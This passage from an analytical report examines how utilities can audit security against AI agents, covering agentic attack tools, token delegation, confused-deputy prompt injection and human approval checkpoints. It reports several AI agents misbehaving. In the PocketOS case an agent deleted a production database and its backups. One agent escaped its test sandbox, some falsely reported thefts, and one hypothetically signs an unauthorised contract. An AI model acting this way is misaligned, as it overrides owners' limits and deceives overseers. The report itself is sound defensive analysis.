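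Nguyen assumed that *sophisticated* attacks would always be expensive, and the ARTEX evidence doesn't quite contradict this. ARTEX has made it cheap to carry out ordinary attacks competently and persistently. That is enough to threaten a utility that has neglected an old system, and the FBI found ARTEX good at exploiting supplier portals, employee applications and legacy services. There is much less evidence that it threatens organisations that have closed off the easy ways in.

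Google expects that to change. In mid-November 2026, it forecast that sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks would emerge within three to six months, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*. Google sells security products and so may benefit from the warning, but an auditor can check the forecast in May 2027, when the six months end.

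About fifty experts who met in Washington in July 2025 were more sceptical. They broadly agreed that attackers' adoption of AI had been incremental, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026). Phishing, stolen passwords and known vulnerabilities still worked well, so attackers had little reason to build anything new. The federation published the paper in January 2026, but the experts met before Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign. They were right that attackers would keep using familiar techniques. But attackers' lack of incentive to build new tools mattered less once someone else had built ARTEX and given it away.

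Some of them also expected defenders to use AI to fix flaws so quickly that attackers would turn from exploiting software to deceiving people. That had not clearly happened by late 2026. Google counted 22 zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that have no fix yet) in August, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. But August may have been unusual, and the count may have risen because investigators were looking harder.

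Defenders have gained as well. Spider's Web reports that an autonomous OpenAI system found 948 distinct flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, which developers could then work on fixing. Attacks by agents are also easy to notice for now. In one intrusion in @IT's *「人間とは明らかに違う」、15分でシステム深部に入り込むARTEX ログで分かる攻撃の特徴と痕跡*, ARTEX generated 27 logged events in 23 seconds while checking what a stolen account could do. In other cases, security software stopped the agents from spreading, or the account they had stolen lacked the permissions they needed. Least privilege, giving each account only the access its task requires, therefore still lowers p when the intruder is an agent.

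Lohn collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers, such as their choice of whom to strike and when, and nine that it favours defenders, such as their ability to design and observe their own networks. Lohn concluded that AI would not push all of these arguments in the same direction. How much an organisation benefits from AI also depends on its staff. The experts in Washington thought that alert overload, compliance duties and the cost of connecting new tools were slowing defenders' use of AI, particularly in regulated sectors. Many utilities are in such sectors, and a small utility may have nobody available to install the fixes that AI helps produce.

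Most of the detailed figures come from companies with a commercial interest. Anthropic described the misuse of its own product, while Check Point, CrowdStrike, Google and Microsoft sell security services. When Anthropic published its account in 2025, outsiders had little way to check it. A year later, CISA described incidents it had handled itself, which confirms that attackers use agents in real intrusions. CISA did not say how many incidents there were, how many attacks succeeded or whether any reached physical equipment.

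Agreement between reports can also be weaker evidence than it appears, because the reports draw on one another. The FBI, for instance, relied on the internet-scanning company Censys when it reported over 1,600 exposed ARTEX consoles. Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* gives Censys's count as 1,465 machines. About 650 of them sat in two blocks of identically configured hosting, leaving roughly 815 that looked distinct. Some of those 815 may belong to legitimate testers rather than attackers.

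### Time to exploit and time to patch

Attackers can use a security patch to locate the flaw it repairs. Google's researchers found an exposed server running a program that compares the code of popular web applications before and after a patch, looks for the flaw, writes an attack and launches it. According to Help Net Security, the program needed no human involvement. An organisation that waits a month to install a patch can no longer assume that attackers will need most of that month to work out what the patch fixed.

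Check Point's *The Autonomous Security Platform Built for Attacker Speed*, a promotional post, puts the average time from disclosure of a flaw to confirmed exploitation at 2.3 years in 2018 and about 10 hours in 2026. These figures are hard to interpret because they cover only flaws that attackers exploited, and most flaws are never exploited. If Check Point groups flaws by year of disclosure, the 2026 figure also leaves out any that attackers will first exploit in 2027 or later, which shortens the average.

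Reports of very fast exploits need checking too. After developers patched two flaws in the programming language PHP on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits that didn't work appeared online, and defenders had to test each one.

Even if 10 hours is far too low, many patching schedules would still be too slow. Suppose the water company installs updates once a month. A patch released at a random time waits about 15 days on average. Weekly updates would cut the average to three and a half days, but if attackers had a working exploit within 10 hours, they could use it for most of that time. The company therefore has to decide which updates can't wait for the next scheduled date, and which systems it could take off the internet.

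For the first decision, CISA recommends its Binding Operational Directive 26-04, *Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. The directive is compulsory for federal civilian agencies, and CISA offers it to other organisations, such as water companies, as an optional way to decide which vulnerabilities to fix first. If a company can't install an update promptly, CISA suggests removing the affected system or using a compensating control, which is another way to reduce the same risk. For example, the company might put a supplier portal behind a private connection until it can install the update. Equipment that runs pumps and valves is often harder to update or disconnect.

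### Minutes to decide

Once an intruder is inside, the organisation has to notice the intrusion, decide what to do and contain the attack, for instance by disabling an account or disconnecting a server, before the intruder reaches something important. In one campaign that Google investigated, attackers usually took about four hours to get from the first compromised account to deep access, but only 15 minutes in the fastest case. Microsoft saw an agent go from searching for leaked credentials to stealing data in five minutes.

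Roth observes that an alert can arrive in seconds, while the decision to take a working system offline can still take an hour. An hour would be soon enough in the usual four-hour case but much too long in the others. Faster detection would help little, because most of the delay comes after the alert, while someone tries to reach a manager with the authority to decide.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, also concluded that the hardest gaps are organisational, including approval chains that still require a person to sign off, as quoted by Help Net Security. It drew partly on a private briefing with more than 800 heads of security, some of whose organisations had already been attacked with these tools.

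CISA recommends preapproved containment, in which an organisation decides in advance which actions staff may take during an incident, tests them, and names the people who may carry them out without further approval. The water company might authorise its night operator to disable any supplier's remote account and disconnect the office network from the maintenance system. Managers still make the decision, but they make it before an incident, when they have time to ask the plant engineers what would stop working.

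Preapproval also means that a false alarm can interrupt real work within minutes. For example, the night operator might disable a supplier's account while the supplier is repairing a pump. Preapproval therefore makes most sense for actions that are easy to reverse, and the company should say in advance what evidence is enough to justify them. It also has to trust the operator to act, since someone who expects a reprimand for a false alarm will probably phone the manager anyway.

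### Two tests an operator can run

An operator can test whether attacks on it are still expensive by hiring qualified testers to attack a system it has neglected, such as the old supplier portal. The testers use an automated tool and have a fixed budget. A limit of $1,500 in model fees would be generous for one target, since it matches the top of Check Point's estimate for the campaign against ten. The testers record how far the agents get, how much the attack costs, and whether anyone at the company notices.

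The owner of every system involved in the test must agree in writing, and the testers should block the agents from reaching anything else, including plant controls. In November 2026, the software company WorkOS confirmed that a researcher's ARTEX agent had escaped its test environment and breached one of the company's internal applications. A person should also confirm each success the agents report, because agents in the cryptocurrency campaign reported thefts when no money had moved.

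If the agents get in, the company can no longer assume that the portal is too obscure to be worth attacking. The company learns much less from a failed attempt, because even an attack with a 20 per cent chance of success fails four times out of five. To be 95 per cent confident that the chance of success is below 2 per cent, it would need about 150 independent attempts, all of them failures. After a failed test, it would do better to find out which defence stopped the agents and then check whether its other neglected systems have the same defence.

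The other test is a timed containment drill. The company gives a test account the same access as a supplier's, and an exercise leader triggers a realistic alert about it at an awkward time, such as 2 a.m. on a Sunday. Observers record when someone reads the alert, when someone with authority decides to disable the account, and when the account stops working. Only the exercise leader and a safety contact should know the time in advance, because staff who expect a drill will be waiting for the alert.

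Suppose it takes four minutes to read the alert, 52 to find a manager who will approve the action, and three to disable the account. The response would take 59 minutes, which is fast enough to stop an intruder who needs four hours but not one who needs 15 minutes. Buying a faster alarm could save at most four minutes. If the company authorises the night operator to disable supplier accounts and repeats the drill a few weeks later, it can see whether the 52-minute delay is gone or the operator still calls the manager first.

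## Does a valid credential still show who is acting, and for whom?

When a water company engineer logs in to change a pump setting, her login identifies her, because only she should have her password, and her account's permissions determine what she may do. Nobody asks whom she is acting for, since her job makes that obvious. If the setting turns out to be wrong, her manager knows whom to call.

Security specialists distinguish four concepts. Authentication is checking who is acting, and authorisation is deciding what they may do. Delegation is one party acting with authority given by another for a stated purpose. Attribution is tracing an action afterwards to whoever must answer for it. When an agent acts, these can involve different parties. It might work through an engineer's account, at a planner's request, with permissions the IT department set up for a different job. An organisation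 that still treats a valid login as settling all four is relying on an assumption it should test.

### One request with a borrowed token

Suppose Ortiz, a maintenance planner at the water company, signs in at 8 a.m. with her password and a code from her phone. The company's identity service gives her computer an access token, a digitally signed piece of text that lets her use other systems for eight hours without signing in again. In the afternoon, she asks an AI agent on her computer to clear the overdue work orders for pump station 3. The agent runs under her account, so it can use her token.

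The agent finds, among the work orders, a contractor's report that recommends a higher chlorine dose. It sends the maintenance system a request to change the setting, with Ortiz's token attached. The maintenance system checks that the identity service signed the token, that the token has not expired, and that Ortiz's role allows her to request such changes. All three checks pass, so the system accepts the request and logs that Ortiz made it at 2.07 p.m.

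The system has correctly verified that the identity service issued this token to Ortiz. It can't determine whether she, an agent or a thief sent the request, because anyone who obtains an ordinary access token can use it. It also has no record of what she asked the agent to do, so it can't determine whether a new dose was part of the job, or whether the idea came from her or from the contractor.

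The OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used standards for logging in online, considers sharing people's credentials with agents the most pressing security threat to agent systems. In the foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026), members of its working group report that private equity firms let AI assistants use partners' credentials to access email and document systems, and that insurers have agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. The group names no firms and gives no counts, so the reports show that sharing happens in serious settings but not how often.

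Sharing a password with an agent also makes it harder to detect a thief who uses it. Security software looks for accounts that behave oddly, and a sudden burst of hundreds of requests an hour overnight used to be a good sign of theft. If Ortiz's agent works that way every night, the security team will probably set the software to ignore it, and a thief with her password could then send just as many requests without triggering an alert.

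A partial remedy is to tie each token to a secret key on the user's device, so that a thief who copies only the token can't use it. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, recommends this for both people and software. But an agent that runs on Ortiz's computer under her account can usually use the key too, and the log would still show only Ortiz.

### The confused deputy

In 1988, Norm Hardy described a simpler form of this problem. Many customers used a compiler, a program that turns source code into software a computer can run, on a shared machine. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The operator's billing file was in the same directory. Customers could tell the compiler where to save its debugging output, and one gave the name of the billing file. The customer had no permission to change that file, but the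 compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy. It held authority from one party and used it for another, and the operating system checked only whether the compiler could write to the file. Hardy proposed that customers hand over a permission along with the file name. The compiler would then use the customer's authority to write the customer's file and its own to write the statistics.

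Prompt injection turns an agent into a confused deputy. Suppose someone has added an instruction to the contractor's report that any software reading it should set the dose to maximum before closing the work order. The contractor can't change the dose, but Ortiz can request a change, and the agent acts with her authority.

Hardy's remedy is harder to apply to AI agents. His compiler received the file name in a known place, separate from everything else. Language models process instructions and data as one stream of text (Maiti, 2026, *Caging the Agents*), so an agent can't reliably track whose authority is behind each sentence.

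Maiti also describes an experiment in which Shapira and colleagues spent two weeks attacking agents in a live laboratory. The agents carried out file commands for people who were not their owners, and disclosed 124 email records to someone with no right to see them. An attacker also gained control of an agent by changing a display name to impersonate its owner. The water company therefore has to check the identity of both the agent and the people instructing it, because a strong credential for the agent is of limited use if anyone who calls himself Ortiz in a chat window can give it orders.

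### Controls written for people

Many controls depend on unstated facts about people. For example, the CIP-004 standard for the North American power grid requires utilities to train staff and check their criminal history before giving them access to important control systems, and to remove that access within 24 hours of dismissing them. An agent has no criminal history to check. A utility can test an agent before connecting it, but the result may not hold after the developer updates the model. If the agent uses the account of an engineer who passed the checks, the utility's records will show full compliance.

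According to CyberScoop, passwords, biometric scans and two-factor checks all rest on the assumption that a person is at the other end. The code from Ortiz's phone shows that she was probably there at eight in the morning, but not that she was involved at 2.07. The company could ask for a new code before every change, but she might soon approve the prompts without reading them. If the company gives the agent access to the codes to avoid interrupting her, the second factor no longer shows that she was there.

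Companies usually create and remove accounts when the personnel department reports that someone has joined, moved or left, but nobody hires or dismisses an agent. When Ortiz leaves, the IT department disables her account, which may stop an agent using it halfway through a job the company still needs. An API key, a string of characters that a program presents in place of a password, often has no expiry date, so one she created for another agent may go on working for years. NIST warns that people commonly leave these keys unprotected in configuration files and logs.

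Separation of duties depends on two people being unlikely to make the same mistake or join in the same fraud. Suppose Ortiz's agent requests the higher dose and her supervisor's agent approves it. The log contains two names, but both agents may run on the same model and have read the same doctored report.

Even general security standards depend on connecting actions with actors. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a US think tank, makes this point about SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, in *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), and argues that attribution becomes very difficult when agents can create further agents.

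Still, Nguyen goes too far in claiming that every access system was built on the assumption that an identity belongs to a person. Companies have long given accounts to backup programs, web servers and payroll software. Those programs mostly followed steps their developers had set in advance, so a company could decide what access to give each program by finding out what it did.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) uses an example to show why agents fit neither pattern. A company uses an agent to process invoices, and its subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. An employee would recognise the renewal as a new contract and ask someone. Conventional software would stop, because renewals are outside its rules. An agent might infer that renewing helps it process the invoices, and pay. The supplier and the amount may both be within its limits, even though nobody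 authorised it to commit the company to a contract. It is therefore no longer safe to assume that whatever logs in will be either a person with some judgement or a program with fixed behaviour, which is a narrower assumption than Nguyen's.

Vendors often support claims like Nguyen's with the ratio of machine to human identities. In 2025, CyberArk put it at 82 to 1 and Entro Security at 144 to 1. Both companies sell products that manage machine identities, and the ratio depends heavily on what they count, since certificates, service accounts and API keys all qualify. Most of these identities have nothing to do with AI agents. A high ratio can even be a sign of good practice. If the water company replaces one key shared by nine agents with a separate credential for each, it is safer, but its count rises from one to nine. The company would learn more by counting the non-human accounts that can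 change a pump setting and have no named owner.

### Separate identities and narrower tokens

The OpenID Foundation group's most important recommendation is to give each agent its own identity, linked to its software and to the person or organisation it works for. The maintenance system could then log that an agent made the request and apply different rules to it. An auditor would still need to ask what counts as one agent, because two agents that run on the same model can behave very differently if they have different instructions, and an agent may start other agents to do part of its work.

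Another repair is to issue short-lived credentials that each cover only one task. The group's members had seen companies store tokens that lasted four months for agents to use, and they recommend that most tokens expire within minutes. OpenAI describes an arrangement in which the company creates a token when someone assigns a task, and the agent's software exchanges it for narrower ones as it needs each system. A thief who finds an expired token gains nothing. But software works quickly, so a misled agent could still do a good deal of damage in the ten minutes before its token expired.

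It also helps to keep credentials out of the agent's reach. Maiti, a security executive, describes nine agents in use at a health technology company. One had 12 API keys in a single settings file, and any program on another agent's machine could read that agent's stored credentials. In the company's new design, a separate program holds the keys and adds them to the agent's requests. The agent never receives the keys, so it can't leak them, but it can still send a harmful request, which will go through if the destination, size and rate are within limits. Maiti helped to develop the architecture he was assessing, though the exposed keys are a straightforward finding.

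To record delegation, a company can use token exchange, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that sets many of the internet's technical standards, published in 2020 as RFC 8693. The agent sends the identity service Ortiz's token along with proof of its own identity. If company policy allows this agent to act for her, the service issues a new token that might include these lines:

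```
"sub": "ortiz@water.example",
"act": { "sub": "maintenance-agent-7" },
"scope": "workorders:read workorders:close"
```

The "sub" field (for subject) identifies the person whose authority the agent is using, and "act" (for actor) identifies the agent. The "scope" field lists what the agent may do, in this case reading and closing work orders. A real token would also include its issuer, its intended recipient and its expiry time. If the agent tried to change the chlorine dose with this token, the maintenance system would reject the request, even though Ortiz could request the change herself.

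This works only if the receiving system reads the "act" field and enforces the scope. An old maintenance system that reads only "sub" will still record every action as Ortiz's. RFC 8693 lets a token list earlier agents as well as the current one by nesting "act" fields, but the earlier entries are for information only, and receiving systems must not base access decisions on them. The OpenID Foundation group says that existing token formats do not cleanly represent a request that passes from a person through several agents. The last system in the chain may receive only the last agent's identity.

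Cloud providers have begun to build delegation into their products. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, documents how to attach a user's details to an agent's token, so that other systems can apply the user's permissions without the agent holding the user's credentials. A small utility may be able to buy much of this, but it would still have to decide which agent may act for whom.

### A correct token and the wrong dose

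Suppose the water company adopts all these repairs. Ortiz asks the agent to adjust the chlorine at station 3 to match the latest laboratory result, which calls for 1.4 milligrams per litre. The agent receives a token that identifies both Ortiz and the agent, covers only the dose at station 3 and expires in ten minutes. The agent then reads the doctored report and requests 4.0 milligrams per litre instead.

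Every check passes. The token is strong evidence that the identity service allowed this agent to change this setting for Ortiz, but no evidence that she wanted 4.0. A field for the purpose of each request wouldn't solve the problem, because if the agent fills it in, it will probably write something like "adjust dose as the report requires".

The company could make the permission more specific. NIST points to an extension called Rich Authorization Requests, which lets a program ask for permission in detail. If the token covered only doses between 1.2 and 1.6, the maintenance system could refuse a dose of 4.0. But someone has to know the acceptable range beforehand, and a company that knows it could also set the limit in the pump controller, where it would apply to people as well.

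Permissions are harder to set for open-ended work. Ortiz gives the agent a backlog of work orders because she hasn't read them all, so she can't list every permissible action in advance. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, ask how anyone can apply least privilege to an agent when its actions may not be fully predictable at the start. Nobody has a general answer. A narrow token limits how many wrong things an agent can do but makes it somewhat less useful, and something else has to catch the wrong actions the token still allows.

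### Where the standards stand

The draft paper by Booth and colleagues, which NIST published in February 2026, consists largely of questions like that one. They ask how an agent could prove its authority for a specific action, how it might convey its intent, and how to link its actions to a human authorisation so that nobody can later deny them. They propose a project to demonstrate answers with commercially available products. At first, it would cover only agents inside an enterprise, where the owner controls both the agent and the systems it uses, and not outside agents from untrusted sources. A water company whose suppliers send their own agents to its portal would therefore get little help with those agents from the initial project.

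The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). In an August blog post, NIST drew on the public comments to argue that companies were repeating old mistakes, such as sharing passwords and granting broad access, to get agents running quickly. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse.

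*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed on 27 October with ten design principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they call for each agent to have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and for access that is minimal, temporary and revocable. They also call for a record of the agent's actions that the agent can't alter. NIST says that stopping a confused deputy takes several of these measures together, including access decisions that follow fixed rules outside the model. It also acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle. An auditor can therefore use the principles to find gaps but can't expect any product to satisfy them all. A detailed practice guide is still to come.

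At the IETF, the basic parts are further along than the standards specific to agents. RFC 8693 is finished, but OpenAI notes that the IETF document it cites on how agents should authenticate and obtain authorisation is an individual draft, not an IETF standard. NIST also mentions emerging work such as Transaction Tokens, which would carry details of an authorisation through a chain of people and agents and narrow that authorisation at each step. A supplier that claims to comply with "the IETF standard for AI agents" should therefore have to say which document it means.

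The OpenID Foundation group adds that even with better tokens, a company still needs a way to decide which outside issuers to trust. Many companies keep lists of trusted issuers by hand, which becomes impractical as agents from more organisations deal with one another. The group suggests OpenID Federation, in which trusted authorities vouch for issuers in a form that software can check. This is one of the foundation's own standards, but companies would still need a way to decide which issuers to trust if they chose a different framework.

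OpenAI's guide is the most practical of these documents for a company that already has agents. It advises security teams to establish, for each request, who is acting, for whom, for what purpose and within what limits, and how another system could verify the answers. It also advises against giving agents long-lived API keys. In March, however, the OpenID group had complained that direct access to most AI models, including OpenAI's, still required such keys. The water company should check what its supplier supports before adopting the advice as policy.

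Governments have the same problem. A US intelligence official said the government had no identity system shared across agencies for something like an autonomous bot, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents*. Without one, a federal agency that receives a request from another agency's bot has no common way to check who sent it.

Some infrastructure companies are testing agents that help decide who gets access. Biometric Update's *NIST, European telcos converge on identity as foundation for agentic AI* describes a trial by Deutsche Telekom and Vodafone in which AI turns contract terms into rules for access to their networks. A Vodafone manager says an agent can finish in a day what takes an engineer several weeks. The companies try each new rule in a dry run, require a person to approve high-risk changes, introduce rules gradually and feed the system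 contradictory data to find its weaknesses. These precautions are sensible because a mistake in an access rule could give many people or agents permissions that look valid.

### Meta and PocketOS

Nguyen's main example of failed identity is the Meta incident, in which an employee exposed sensitive data after acting on a post that an agent had made without approval. In Nguyen's account, nobody stole a credential, and the employee was a real person who apparently used their own access.

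The agent was also able to post without approval, which is a failure of authorisation. Its guidance was wrong, and the employee trusted it. Meta's systems let that employee put sensitive data where others could see it, which could have happened after bad advice from a human colleague. A separate identity for the agent might have helped if it had produced a clear label, such as "written by an agent, not reviewed", and the label had made the employee more careful. Nguyen does not say whether the post had such a label. On his evidence, the incident is at least as much about people relying on agents as about credentials.

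The PocketOS case concerns permissions more directly. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* reports that an AI agent ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task and responded by deleting the entire production database and backups of PocketOS, which provides software to automotive businesses. The company's chief executive claimed the agent could bypass guardrails because it had blanket permission to run deletion commands without confirmation.

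That explanation comes from the head of the company that lost the data, so it deserves some caution. If it is right, "bypassing" is an odd word for what the agent did, because the agent had blanket permission and the systems did what their settings allowed. A unique identity for the agent would have helped investigators establish what deleted the database, but it wouldn't have prevented the deletion. Restricting the agent's credential so that it couldn't delete the database would have protected the data, and keeping backups out of that credential's reach would have made the deletion recoverable.

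The FDD calls cases like this authority failures, meaning that someone permitted an agent to do something it should never have been able to do, and argues that most agent failures are of this kind. It gives no count to support "most", but the description fits PocketOS well. A company that responded to either incident only by buying a system to register its agents would have left the main weakness in place.

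### Tracing actions and revoking access

An auditor can test attribution by trying to trace a random sample of recent changes. She draws the sample from the logs of the systems that received the changes, such as the maintenance system, because the agents' own logs may leave out work done with a borrowed credential. The sample should include changes recorded under employees' names. For each change, she tries to establish whether a person or an agent made it, which agent it was, who assigned the task, and what the task was.

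The auditor should accept only records made at the time of the action. If she asks Ortiz why the dose at station 3 changed in March, Ortiz may give a reasonable explanation for a change she never knew about. It is better to ask Ortiz whether she made the change herself, then compare her answer with the log from her computer. The auditor can also have a colleague make a few harmless changes through an agent beforehand, without telling the auditor which they are. If the auditor attributes those changes to people, her other results are probably too favourable as well.

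Separate results for account, actor and task are more useful than a single score. Suppose an auditor can trace 96 per cent of the changes at a company back to an account, 70 per cent to a particular person or agent, and 35 per cent to a stated task. The company's logins work, but it can't show that anyone asked for most of the changes. It might start by requiring a work order number with every request an agent makes.

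The other test is to revoke one agent's access everywhere and time how long it takes. MeriTalk reports that at an industry event on 2 December 2026, Nitin Pillai of the security company Appgate listed the inability to disable a compromised agent quickly as one of three common gaps. Appgate has a commercial interest because it is developing a product for this purpose, but participants at a NIST workshop in May had raised a similar concern. They noted that isolating one computer may not contain an agent that can use several connected services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

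Disabling an agent's account may not end its access or stop its work. OpenAI warns that ending a task may not cancel a token that another service already holds, and that cancelling a credential does not stop work already under way. Many systems check a token's signature and expiry date without contacting the identity service, so they keep accepting the token after the service has disabled the agent.

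The water company should choose an agent that can be shut down without harm, and agree with the plant's managers on what happens to any half-finished job. The test measures the time from the report that the agent must be stopped until every system rejects its credentials and neither the agent nor anything it started is still running. After staff disable the agent, testers use harmless requests to try each of its existing tokens and keys on every system it could reach, and look for tasks or other agents it had started.

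Suppose the identity service disables the agent in two minutes, but the maintenance system accepts its old token for another 50 minutes. The supplier portal accepts the agent's API key until Monday afternoon, because the only person who knew about the key was away for the weekend. The company can reduce the first delay by shortening the life of its tokens. For the portal, it needs to replace the key with a credential that expires and make someone on duty at weekends responsible for cancelling it.

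## Is human judgement still in the path of consequential decisions?

A request can carry a valid token and still specify the wrong dose, and organisations have mostly relied on people to catch that kind of error. A human checkpoint is a point where a person must approve an action, or would in practice notice a bad one and stop it. An auditor has to find out whether people are still at those points and, if so, how many errors they catch.

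### Checkpoints that nobody designed

Organisations create some checkpoints deliberately, such as approval steps, separation of duties and the two-person rule. The two-person rule requires two people to act together, as when a bank vault needs two keys. These checkpoints appear in written procedures, so removing one means changing the procedure, and somebody may object.

Other checkpoints exist only because people do the work. Suppose the water company's engineer has to enter new chlorine settings at 60 pump stations, one at a time, which takes two days. If she has miscalculated, the readings from the first few stations will look odd before she reaches the tenth, and she will stop. An agent could enter all 60 in a minute, too quickly for those readings to reveal the mistake. Nobody intended the two days as a safety measure, and the company would have been glad to shorten them.

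Checkpoints like this disappear without anyone deciding to remove them, because no process document mentions them. A team that automates a procedure usually works from the written version and reproduces each step. If the written steps are to calculate the settings, enter them and get approval, the new system will do all three. The project manager can then truthfully report that it preserves every documented control, even though nobody now waits to see whether the first few settings were wrong.

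A designed checkpoint can have an undesigned part too, such as the engineer's habit of phoning the sender about odd numbers.

People can easily overrate these informal checks. Nobody counted the errors that the engineer missed, she was sometimes away on holiday, and people who type 60 settings by hand make mistakes that software wouldn't. An auditor should therefore ask staff for specific examples of problems that someone caught, and ask what would catch each one now.

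### How a checkpoint disappears

The most obvious way to lose a checkpoint is to automate it, as the water company did with routine requests. INFORMS's *The Agentic Governance Gap* (2026), an opinion column, argues that organisations adopt agents specifically to remove the human bottleneck. Even then, they may give up human review by default, as Nguyen thinks, because nobody asks what it was for.

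A company can also keep a checkpoint but raise its threshold. Suppose a supervisor must approve any change in the chlorine dose of more than 0.1 milligrams per litre, and the company raises that threshold to 0.5 to clear a backlog. An agent can then raise the dose by 0.4 six times, adding 2.4 milligrams per litre in total, without anyone's approval.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask permission before running most commands, but many users have chosen to skip some or all of these prompts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), by June 2026 almost half of active command-line users had written standing rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of the rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypassed the prompts.

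Approvals can also become routine. Claude Code users approved 97 per cent of permission prompts, up from the 93 per cent reported earlier in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Most of the commands were probably harmless and a careful reader would have approved them too, so the high rate doesn't prove carelessness. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent showed them, so they evidently do read some things. But they may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, rather than because they see a danger in it.

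People who face many approval prompts tend to stop paying close attention to them, which is called approval fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity consider approval fatigue a core vulnerability, and that Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to cause it. For instance, an attacker could have an agent submit a hundred harmless requests before the harmful one.

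### When review becomes a dashboard

In US federal agencies, one checkpoint may be reduced to a screen of information. An agency needs an authority to operate before it runs an information system. Traditionally, assessors examine the system's security and write up their findings, and a senior official, called the authorising official, accepts the remaining risk for a fixed period, often three years. This gives the official a reason to read about the system at least once, but the documents may be badly out of date by the third year.

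Continuous authorisation replaces periodic reassessment with monitoring. It builds on NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018). ATARC's *Continuous Authorization to Operate (cATO) Implementation Playbook* (2025) explains that the authorisation needs no end date as long as monitoring keeps supplying the necessary security information. The authorising official remains accountable for the risk and should be able to get that information on demand, ideally from a dashboard or report.

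The Department of Defense's *DevSecOps Continuous Authority to Operate Evaluation Criteria* describes how this works for teams developing military software. Qualifying teams can keep releasing software within an agreed level of risk. Automated tools scan for vulnerabilities and send an alert when a measurement crosses a set threshold. Security staff then investigate, and may start a review that ends with the department revoking the authorisation. An outside firm must also run a penetration test every year. This is more scrutiny than many systems received under the old arrangement.

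The criteria require the authorising official to have real-time access to the results, but an official can have a dashboard and never open it. Alerts help only with problems that someone has set a threshold for. An official who read the results might ask why one agent's account had gained so many permissions since the spring, even though no single addition had triggered an alert.

Nguyen's example of a dashboard that no one must read doesn't apply to every federal system. FedRAMP, the government programme that certifies cloud services for federal use, released new rules in June 2026. Cloud providers must submit a certification report every quarter, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), and FedRAMP's *Collaborative Continuous Monitoring* (2026) requires agencies to review each one. But the rules only recommend that agencies assign appropriate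 staff to do this, and they cover cloud services that agencies buy, not every system that agencies run themselves.

For those other systems, an agency can set its own schedule. Rise8's *Ongoing Authorization*, a guide to the process, recommends starting with quarterly meetings where the authorising official is briefed on the risks and formally renews the authorisation. An auditor could ask the official for the most recent decision that changed because of the monitoring results. If the official can't name one, the system may be very secure, or nobody may be reading the results.

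### Twelve seconds per request

Even a company that requires someone to read every request may not have enough readers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it runs 40 agents and each takes 30 consequential actions an hour, so that

40 × 30 = 1,200 reviews an hour.

Four reviewers have 14,400 seconds between them in that hour (4 × 3,600), so each of the 1,200 requests gets 12 seconds if nobody takes a break.

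If a proper check of a chlorine change takes three minutes, four reviewers can check 80 an hour. The company would need 60 reviewers to check all 1,200 hourly requests. If it kept the four it has, it could run only two agents at the same pace.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this condition oversight saturation and warns that it can begin long before any failure gets through. Months without an accident therefore wouldn't show that anyone was reading.

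Sending more requests to a reviewer can make a system less safe, as *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues. The share of dangerous actions she stops is the share that reaches her multiplied by the share of those she catches. Suppose an automatic filter sends her half of the dangerous actions, and few enough requests overall that she catches 80 per cent of the dangerous ones she sees. She then stops 40 per cent of all dangerous actions. If the company removes the filter and she becomes so tired from reviewing every request that she catches only 10 per cent, she stops only 10 per cent. These numbers are invented, and the company would have to measure its own.

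### Do people catch errors?

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial plants, argued in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation* that automating routine work turns people into supervisors but gives them less of the experience they need to step in when the automation fails (summarised in *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026). She also pointed out that even a highly motivated person can't stay attentive for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens.

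Ben Green applied a similar argument to government in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that called for human oversight and argued that people are largely unable to do what the policies expect of them. He thought such policies could make matters worse, because a faulty algorithm seems acceptable when human oversight is promised. He wanted agencies to show evidence that a proposed form of oversight works before they rely on it. An auditor could reasonably ask for the same evidence.

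Much of the evidence concerns automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did a labelling task with AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants were less likely to correct the errors when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. A reviewer who can approve with one click but must write a paragraph to refuse faces a similar extra effort to correct an error.

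Experts doing their own jobs may be less susceptible to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. Five of the studies that found the bias used paid online workers, who had little reason to take care over questions such as whether a criminal would reoffend. A plant engineer may therefore review chlorine requests more carefully than an online worker labels data.

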